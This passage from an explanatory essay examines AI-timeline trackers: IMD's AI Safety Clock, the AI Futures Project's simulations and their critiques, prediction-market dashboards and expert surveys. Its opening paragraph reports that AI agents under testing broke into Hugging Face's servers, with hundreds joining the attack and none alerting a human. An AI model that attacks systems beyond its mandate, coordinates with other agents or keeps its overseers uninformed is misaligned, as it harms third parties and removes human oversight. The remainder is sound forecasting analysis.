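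Four months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, stresses that none of the agents tried to alert a human (Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*). Few events could match IMD's coordination signal more closely.

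On 5 September the AI Safety Clock was still at 18 minutes, with the explanation IMD had written in March. IMD may simply not have reached its next update, which was roughly due, since the last two came after gaps of about seven and six months. Or the team may have considered the attack and decided that it had already allowed for something similar in March. Because IMD attached no number of minutes to its signals, an outsider can't tell whether the team decided to leave the clock unchanged or hadn't yet met to review it. Either way, the clock wasn't updating in real time, despite its "real-time" feeds. The same page still gave the reading as 29 minutes in its FAQ and described OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as "recently introduced".

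The clock's distance to midnight depends on which of IMD's two definitions of uncontrolled AGI the assessors had in mind. The short definition is autonomous AI that operates without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The July agents arguably fit that, which would put the clock at or past midnight. The longer definition also requires excellence across cognitive tasks and the ability to act physically, and under that one the attack was at most a warning.

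The Doomsday Clock didn't move either. It was at 85 seconds to midnight in late September, when Daniel Holz, who chairs the board that sets it, called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the atomic bomb, as reported in 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). The board announces its setting each January, and nobody expects it to react to a single week. This slow schedule keeps the clock from swinging with the news, but it also means a dramatic event can come and go between readings.

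### A share of the distance

*Frontier Watch*'s index gives the share of the distance to superintelligence that AI has covered, and it falls between Thompson's percentage and IMD's clock. Its author admits that the endpoint is vague.

The percentage depends on the scale as well as the endpoint. Suppose, for illustration, that progress meant METR's time horizon, that it started at one minute, and that superintelligence began at 10,000 hours. A system with a horizon of 40 hours would have covered 0.4% of the distance measured in hours, but 58% on a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings. Anyone who judges by feel that AI is "about halfway" has also chosen a scale, probably without noticing.

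### How people read precise numbers and ranges

All these makers publish a single figure. They might reasonably worry that a range would look weak or make the public trust them less. Psychologists have tested whether people prefer precise figures and whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, though not with AI trackers.

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, gave people the same quantity in coarse or fine units. Across four studies, participants considered an estimate more precise, and were more confident in its accuracy, when it came in finer units. They also thought a product more likely to deliver what it promised when the promise used finer units, and chose accordingly. The effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation, such as being no more exact than one's knowledge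 allows. A clock in seconds probably gains authority in the same way, but may have less with readers who know that a committee chose the number by discussion.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on whether disclosing uncertainty reduces trust. They had 5,780 participants in total and included one on the BBC News website and a preregistered replication with a national sample. People read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true value might be higher or lower. The researchers then asked them how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

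People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. It fell mostly when the uncertainty was in words, and very little when it was a numerical range.

The result may not carry over completely to judged readings, which lack the known margins of error these established statistics had. A range of "5 to 40 minutes to midnight" might well make people wonder what the clock was for. That would be a fair question, and a maker who withholds the range to avoid it keeps people's trust by hiding the reason to doubt the clock. IMD could publish the spread of its assessors' readings at almost no expense. Thompson works alone and has no spread to report, but he could give a low and a high reading, one for each of his definitions of the last point.

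## The AI Futures Project's simulation of arrival dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also relies on judgement, but its forecasters estimate a handful of inputs rather than a single headline figure. They publish a range for most of these inputs, and a computer calculates the dates that follow. A reader who rejects one estimate can replace it and run the calculation again.

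The group became known for *AI 2027*, a story in which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might become superintelligent during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. AGI can't arrive in the past but could take decades, so such forecasts usually have an early peak and a long tail, which puts the median later than the mode.

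### From estimates to a distribution

The story came with a simulation. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses it to estimate when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a milestone well short of superintelligence. A superhuman coder is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

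The simpler of their two models extends METR's time horizons, using the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. The table shows Lifland's inputs, where a year means 2,000 hours of work.

| Input | Median | 80% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months | Judgement between measured trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
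| Horizon that a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years | Guess |
| Length of later doublings | 45% shrinking, 45% constant, 10% growing | none | Guess |
| Extra time to make the coder fast and cheap | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months | Past price falls, adjusted by judgement |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months | Guess |

Only the first input is a measurement. The simulation draws the others at random in each of thousands of runs, producing a distribution of arrival dates. In April 2025, Lifland's median arrival date was August 2027, and the middle 80% of his results ran from October 2025 to 2039.

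More runs reduce the random error in these figures but don't make the assumptions behind them more accurate. *Singularity Forecaster*, the hobby page with 3,000 runs, claims that this number "ensures statistical significance". If half of its runs reach superintelligence by some year, the margin of random error on that 50% is about 1.8 percentage points, and 300,000 runs would cut it to 0.18. But *Singularity Forecaster* also sets the ceiling of today's methods at 8 on its capability scale and AGI at 10, so at those settings AGI always requires a scientific breakthrough. With the ceiling at 11, it wouldn't, and more runs can't show which ceiling is right.

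Lifland puts more weight on his other model. It starts from the date when AI saturates RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work at an AI company. His median gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. Those of FutureSearch, a firm of professional forecasters, add up to about 75. (Medians of lopsided ranges don't strictly add, but the comparison gives an idea of the disagreement.)

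One gap is the step from tasks with automatic scoring to tasks without it. Lifland guessed 1 to 18 months for part of this step, multiplied by 2 to 10 to cover the rest, and then kept only 10% to 50% of the result because AI would already have made some of the progress. He asked o3-mini, an AI model, to combine the three ranges. It gave 0.8 to 45 months, which he thought seemed "roughly right". His account is unusually candid, and it shows how little evidence supports some of the inputs.

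The forecasters then adjusted the results for anything the models omit. Jurkovic's final median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

The assumption about later doublings has the largest consequences. Suppose the first doubling takes T months and each one after that takes a fraction r of the time of the one before. All future doublings together take:

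T + Tr + Tr² + … = T / (1 − r)

In these runs, Lifland and Jurkovic make each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, so r is 0.9. With a first doubling time, T, of 4.5 months, all the doublings together take 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. This growth is hyperbolic, and it comes from a rule about doublings rather than a fitted curve.

The starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula. If the best system of March 2025 had managed tasks of 15 seconds instead of 15 minutes, the formula would still give December 2028 as the date when the horizon becomes infinite. The date depends heavily on r. Setting r to 0.95 makes the total 90 months and moves the date to September 2032. Yet after three doublings the two versions differ by only about three weeks, which is far too little to detect in METR's data.

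The next table applies each shape to the median inputs, leaving out the smaller adjustments and any help that AI gives to AI research.

| Later doublings | Lifland's requirement: 10 years | Jurkovic's requirement: 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each 10% shorter | April 2028 | August 2027 |
| Constant | April 2031 | December 2028 |
| Each 10% longer | March 2039 | February 2031 |

Lifland's requirement is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the date by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight if each doubling is faster than the last. The assumption that doublings speed up is itself a guess, and it makes the forecast less sensitive to the guess about the requirement, so the forecast can look more robust than it is.

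All three dates for Lifland's requirement are later than his published median of August 2027, mainly because his model separately includes AI speeding up AI research before the superhuman coder arrives. Even the runs labelled "exponential" in his model therefore grow faster than exponentially.

That part of the code contained a mistake, which the group disclosed in December 2025. If AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.1 today and 8.5 once the superhuman coder exists, the code should have used a factor of 1.87 halfway there, but it used 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the mistake made their median about nine months too early.

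The AI Futures Project gave two reasons to expect each doubling to take less time than the last. METR's time horizons had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, though the group acknowledged that the faster figure came from few data points. They also thought that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks, but they didn't know whether this would hold for AI.

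The AI Futures Project argued more generally on its blog that if some future AI outperforms people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite, so the trend must "shoot to infinity in finite time". A physicist replied in the comments that such curves are "unphysical" and that an exponential is the natural default.

The argument is sound as a point about definitions, but it doesn't give a date or a growth curve. The horizon could grow exponentially for years before the measure stopped making sense. Real tasks also have a maximum length. A 40-year career is 80,000 working hours, and if the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months, it would pass that length in January 2032 and still be finite.

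### titotal's critique and the reply

A computational physicist who writes as titotal went through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025) objects most strongly to the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. This makes growth "superexponential", which only means faster than exponential and describes infinitely many curves. titotal drew two such curves, each with three adjustable numbers, that closely matched METR's data. One became infinite by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

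METR's historical data are consistent with both the 10% rule and METR's average trend, even though the two forecasts differ by years. For the six years before March 2025, the 10% rule gives about nine doublings and the average trend gives about ten, a difference within METR's margin of error.

titotal also criticised the treatment of the measured inputs. The model fixed the starting horizon at exactly 15 minutes, although METR publishes error bars for it. It also took the recent pace as the basis for a long-term trend, when the faster growth might have been a temporary bump. Another complaint was that the write-up misdescribed what the code did. For example, Lifland and Jurkovic showed a curve that predicted the saturation of RE-Bench in 2026, but the simulation drew the saturation date from each forecaster's own range. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

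The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the critique under its scheme for rewarding people who find errors, agreed that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model, and promised to explain that the "exponential" runs also speed up. Its longer *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* also addresses the technical points, but begins with the question of which kinds of futurism are useful, which is probably the real disagreement. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic write that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" because there isn't enough evidence for a conclusive extrapolation.

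This is a reasonable defence of guessing, but it means the simulation can only calculate what follows from its authors' beliefs. Someone who doubts that doubling times will shrink has no reason to change their mind after seeing a distribution that assumes they will.

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. He set the chance of shrinking doubling times at 25%, rising as horizons grew, and made the rate of shrinkage uncertain. He also modelled diminishing returns to research more carefully. The median of the simpler model moved from August 2027 to February 2029, and the median of the other moved from December 2028 to March 2030. These shifts took five weeks, and no new AI system caused them. The largest single change, 13 of the 18 months in the simpler model, came from the treatment of diminishing returns. titotal thought the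 revision answered some of the objections but not most of them.

### A new model and earlier medians

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models at the end of December. It predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than they had, largely because its authors now expected less help from AI before that point.

The new model has a different milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute and estimates how much of it an automated coder would need. Until August 2026, it derived that amount from a required time horizon, which the forecasters still had to guess. The model also covers later stages up to superintelligence, but the medians the group usually quotes are for the automated coder. In early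 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about one year after the automated coder, and Lifland expected it about two years after.

The simulated arrival date still depends heavily on the assumed shape of growth. One reader of titotal's critique set the new model so that horizons no longer grew faster than exponentially with effective compute, and in that run the automated coder didn't arrive until 2042.

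Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The changes were partly due to new measurements. METR had changed its task suite, and recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5.

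Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement by a factor of three removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is a little over six months, or about a third of his total shift. The correction may well have been sensible, but a reader who saw only the new median would attribute the whole shift to changes in AI, when part of it came from the lower requirement.

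A rough calculation shows how much the forecast still depends on acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, and reaching 2,000 hours from there takes almost 11 doublings. At a constant four months per doubling, that would happen around September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median.

### Coding speed and revenue as alternatives

By August the group had become dissatisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of the method: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will accelerate. A year earlier, titotal had made much the same objection.

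They therefore added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to the level they guess it would have reached by then. The other, which they prefer, uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. In the simplest form of this method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the automated coder's level.

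Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that it must reach 20, and that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. That amount must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends heavily on today's uplift, for which he cites very different estimates.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date when uplift reaches 20 |
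|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | April 2030 |
| 1.7 | Private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for all AI research work | August 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |

The doubling time is no more certain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. But the first figure is the median among 30 heavy users of the company's coding tool, while the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo corrected for an unusually strong model and got about 3.5 months, then chose five, partly out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth.

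A reader asked how any speed-up could show that a company no longer needs programmers, since an AI that only multiplies human work produces nothing without humans. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do will eventually reach 100%. That assumption may be true, but it concerns the same event whose date the model is meant to estimate.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

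In the same update, the group clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the group hadn't thought much about this, and some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Anyone who expects a pause should therefore expect a later date than the group's median.

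### Grading the scenario against events

Kokotajlo and Lifland also use *AI 2027* itself as a forecasting tool. They compare its predictions with events, estimate how fast reality is moving relative to the story, and stretch the rest of the story to match. In effect, the calculation is:

pace = months the scenario needed to reach a value / months reality needed

In the scenario, for instance, AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario was published in April and reached $500 billion in October. The rise took about six months instead of two, so valuations grew at about a third of the scenario's pace.

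In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI automates coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take 32 months, until December 2027. They then moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years. In July they raised their estimate of the pace to about 75% based on preliminary data, and the August update gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

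These percentages depend on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combine the predictions. Grouping predictions first into categories, such as benchmarks or revenue, gives 58% to 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer grouping, which stops a subject with many predictions from dominating the result. But with the same observations, a pace of 58% puts automated coding in April 2028, and a pace of 84% puts it in May 2027.

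A forecast's accuracy can depend on which version of it is graded. METR's 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error. It is fair to grade the model on its correct output, though readers in 2025 saw the erroneous curve.

The group that wrote the scenario also chooses which predictions to grade. In August it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because they were old. *AI 2027* had been far off on one of the mid-2025 benchmarks, expecting the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% when it reached only 74.5%. Old predictions are of little use for measuring the current pace, and the group may have had no other motive for dropping them. It could have avoided doubt about its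 motive by writing a rule in advance for when to retire predictions.

Some values aren't public, so the authors have to estimate both the prediction's starting point and the result. The blog Second Thoughts points out that, by the authors' own figures, uplift had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. It objects that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI does in practice. One of the authors replied that revenue, a measure of practical use, had since overtaken the prediction.

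*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment based on similar events, reached a milder verdict. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as one month behind. Falling one month behind over six months is the same as moving at about 83% of the predicted pace.

Stretching the story's timeline also assumes that the story gets the events right and only their speed wrong. The early part was the easiest to get right. In the section for mid-2026, China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power, which had mostly not happened by August. The percentage can't be used to measure that kind of error.

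### The update of November 2026

In its August update, the group said it felt "somewhat more confident" in its forecasts. Less than three months later, it changed them drastically. METR had studied AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concludes that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later.

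Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the simulated chance of this had been less than 4%. All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is a higher bar than the automated coder because it requires that the company would rather rely on AI than on the world's best human researchers. Lifland's median for it had been about 2030. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

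To get new dates from the old model, they kept only the simulated runs that matched the speed-up factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Fewer than 200 of every 5,000 runs with Kokotajlo's inputs would pass. In the runs that passed, the median arrival date of the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a factor of 1.2 in May made the dates later, because the speed-up had to build more gradually.

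Filtering runs by new evidence is legitimate, but it works best when that evidence was already reasonably likely under the model. Here the surviving runs are improbable ones that combine several unusual guesses. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why. Their simpler extrapolations put the same milestone between July 2027 and mid-2028.

METR's report was the largest single influence on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but outsiders can't check it fully. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees that the AI Futures Project was right to shorten its forecasts, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below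 50%. He also asks why the forecasters needed METR's report to believe what the companies had been saying for months.

Other evidence from inside AI companies suggests later arrival dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that AI completes 80% of real research tasks only up to about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The 2025 model allowed for a gap of 20 times. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder needed a horizon of six months on real work, and raised this to ten years on METR's tasks. Replacing 20 with 41 would add one doubling, or about four months. The same essay also finds slower growth in OpenAI's data from June to October. This is a bigger problem for the forecast, because the resulting delay increases with every doubling still to come.

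## Dashboards of crowd forecasts

Some trackers collect dates from hundreds of forecasters or traders, most of whom give no reasons, whereas the AI Futures Project's dates come from a few people who explain their inputs. Goodheart Labs, a small software maker, runs the *AGI Timelines Dashboard*, which puts forecasts from the websites Metaculus, Manifold and Kalshi on one chart and combines them into a single date. In May 2026 the combined median was 2031, with an 80% range of 2027 to 2043.

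### A median, a mean and a price

Metaculus users each draw a probability distribution over possible arrival dates rather than placing bets, and the site merges everyone's latest forecasts into one distribution. It displays the median and the range that covers the middle half. Recent forecasts count for more. Under its published rule, Metaculus numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest and gives forecast number n a weight of e^√n. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the latest 60 or so have about half the total weight. This keeps the displayed date current, but the number of forecasters shown beside it overstates how many people's views the date reflects.

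Manifold's users trade with play money. In its markets on when something will happen, the payout rises with the year, so the price settles near the traders' expected year, which is a mean. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the criteria of a Metaculus question and had only 23 traders, stood at 2036.4 in April 2026. The Metaculus median had been April 2033 in late February, according to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The same beliefs could produce this three-year gap, because one number is a mean and the other a median. If the system had equal chances of arriving in 2028, 2031, 2035 and 2060, the median would be 2033 and the mean 2038.5.

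Kalshi contracts are traded with real money and pay one dollar if an event happens by a deadline, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of about 40%. That price covers only one deadline, so a dashboard maker who wants a median date has to guess the probabilities for other dates. If the chance is 40% over the next three years, the median is about four years away if the yearly chance stays constant, but it could be decades away if the yearly chance falls. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of Manifold and Metaculus questions, reports that the probability of AGI on Manifold rises fast at first and more slowly after 2029. The post defends that shape because a long wait would suggest that AGI is harder than expected and would give governments time to agree on a pause.

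### What would settle each question

The resolution criteria differ even more than the numbers. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* opened in January 2020 and has the less demanding criteria of the site's two main questions. The other was once titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* and now asks about the first "general AI system".

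| Question | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a text-only Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal, scores 90% on questions about ambiguous pronouns, beats 75% of students on SAT mathematics after training on fewer than ten such exams, and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play |
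| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assembles a complicated model car from written instructions, averages 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in every subject, and solves 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | An AI passes a high-quality Turing test with hostile judges |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI |

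In both Metaculus questions, a single system must meet every condition, so the date depends on whichever condition is met last. AI systems had reached 90% on MMLU by the end of 2023, for example, but the second question can't resolve until one system can also build the model car. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that question for requiring robotics, which an AI scientist wouldn't need, and for not testing long projects or original ideas.

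The weaker question depends on tests that someone has to run, unless a moderator accepts substitutes. The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, was last held in 2019, and AI companies have little commercial reason to limit a model's exposure to SAT papers or time its progress through a game from 1984. The definition of an AI system as "a single unified software system", which Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, is also open to dispute. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it specifically because of the game and the word "unified".

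Headlines leave out these details. When the median forecast for Metaculus's weaker AGI question reached 2026, some 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, The Decoder's headline was *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Even the harder question may be resolved by a system that falls short of AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will hesitate to call that system AGI. Its price implied a 76% chance that he will, but with only seven traders, this is weak evidence.

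Kalshi's question depends on a formal announcement by OpenAI and requires no test. That announcement could come years before a robot builds the model car, or never.

A combined date averages forecasts for different events. In late October 2026, the Metaculus medians were 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI and 8 November 2030 for general AI. Their midpoint is in early April 2029, when by these forecasts the first event will probably have happened and the second probably won't have. Adding a third question would change the average even if no forecaster changed their prediction. Zvi points out that people also use "timelines" for the time until AI takes over AI research, until humans can no longer change course, or until everyone is dead. An average across those would be even harder to interpret.

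### A countdown that ran backwards

Dashboards turn the median forecast date into a countdown by subtracting today's date. If the median doesn't change, the countdown falls by one day each day. The median for weakly general AI did change, so its countdown did not fall at that steady rate.

| Date of the reading | Median | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21.5 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 19.6 months |
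| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 23.6 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 24.9 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10.3 months |

In the almost 11 months between the end of August 2025 and late July 2026, the median moved 16 months later, so the countdown grew by more than five months.

The passage of time alone could have moved the median later. In August 2025 the forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose someone with those beliefs learned nothing by July 2026 except that no system had yet qualified. She would rule out the dates that had passed, which held about 36% of her probability, and scale up the rest. Her new median would be around the middle of 2029, later than the one Metaculus showed. So the countdown can get longer without any bad news about AI, and it does whenever forecasters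 put a lot of probability on the near future and nothing happens.

Forecasts for the harder question support this explanation. In October 2025 their lower quartile was October 2028, so hardly any of the likely dates had passed by July 2026. Over those nine months the median moved eight months earlier, from June 2033 to October 2032, while the median for the weaker question moved ten months later.

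80,000 Hours reports that in the year to February 2026, the date by which Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving moved two years later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic also moved their dates later during 2025. The post argues that one person's revision is more informative than a shift in an aggregate, which can come entirely from a change in who is forecasting. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so 60 newcomers could outweigh the other 1,700 forecasters.

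Metaculus itself does little to explain the forecast. In late October 2025, users could vote on a list of "key factors" on the question's page. A war over Taiwan had 27 votes, a joke about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22, and delays in connecting data centres to the grid had none.

Between July and October 2026 the median moved almost a year earlier. The timing suggests that forecasters were reacting to GPT-6 Astra and to that autumn's results in mathematics. The reading predates the November update in which Lifland and colleagues moved their dates sharply forward. The new countdown was ten months, but the lower quartile was 23 September 2026, more than a month before the reading, so over a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some of it may come from people who haven't revisited their forecasts, and some from people who think that an existing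 system would qualify once somebody ran the tests.

For anyone who is sure that no existing system qualifies, removing that quarter of the distribution moves the median to around autumn 2028, two years away instead of ten months. The displayed countdown combines the time until a more capable AI exists with the time until someone has an existing one play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### Medians that assume AGI arrives

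The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-term questions) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if AGI does arrive by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

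A dashboard that prints "AGI: 2050" has dropped the condition. Multiplying the experts' conditional chances by 0.8 gives the unconditional ones:

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional median is the year when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That is roughly 2057, about halfway between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it treats the panel's median answers as one person's beliefs, but the unconditional median is certain to be later than the conditional one. If the chance of AGI before 2100 were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median this century, even though the conditional median could still be 2050.

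The institute defines AGI far more strictly than Metaculus does. To qualify, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This stricter definition explains some of the gap between the 2050 forecast and Metaculus's forecast of 2030.

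The question settles when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, so panelists are forecasting their colleagues' opinions. This avoids the need to find an impartial judge, but a panelist who expects her colleagues to be slow to acknowledge the system should give a later date than the one by which she expects it to exist. Readers can easily mistake these forecasts for predictions about the technology itself. After the panel's launch, commenters including titotal, the critic of the *AI 2027* simulation, pointed out that the institute had misdescribed a question of this kind. The institute then revised both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

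Metaculus asks forecasters how many months after weakly general AI the first superintelligent AI will appear. In October 2026 the median was 28.1 months, down from 32.8 a year earlier, and the middle half ran from about eight months to almost ten years. A dashboard that added 28.1 months to September 2027 would put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's median for general AI, even though a superintelligence should easily pass the tests for general AI.

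Two things help to explain the contradiction. First, only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the forecasts partly reflect the views of different crowds. Second, when two waiting times both have long tails, the median of their total is usually longer than the sum of their medians, because one long delay is enough to make the whole wait long.

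### The same researchers, 56 years apart

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey, by 2059 in 2022 and by 2047 in 2023. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth survey, in which the year was 2042.

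Survey respondents also estimated when every *occupation* will be fully automatable. Their answer in the fourth round was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for every task, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Although the occupation question is labeled "full automation of labor", respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates differ this way. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of a list of separate puzzles, while "every occupation" makes them picture a working surgeon. A dashboard maker can cite the same survey for either 2042 or 2098.

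The format of the question also affects the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey round, which had 2,778 respondents. Some named the year when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while others gave the chance by a fixed year. The second format tends to produce later dates, and the published figure combines the two.

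Turning the answers into one curve takes further judgement. Each person gives only three points, and Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that an analyst must fit a distribution to each set of points and then combine the distributions. Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The headline date, when the combined chance reaches 50%, is 2042 if the analyst uses the mean of these figures, but later if the analyst uses the median, which is 30%.

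Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. AI Impacts sent its fourth survey to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. Sarma and colleagues warn that such samples may contain too many people who are optimistic about their field. In the 2023 round, most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which eases that worry somewhat. The opposite bias is also possible, because AI Impacts recruits people who have published conference or journal papers, and the leading AI companies now publish fewer of those. Portfolio adds that the data were more than 18 months old when they appeared in September 2026. The researchers had answered in December 2024, before any of the models that now lead the benchmarks existed.

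### Waiting years to be paid

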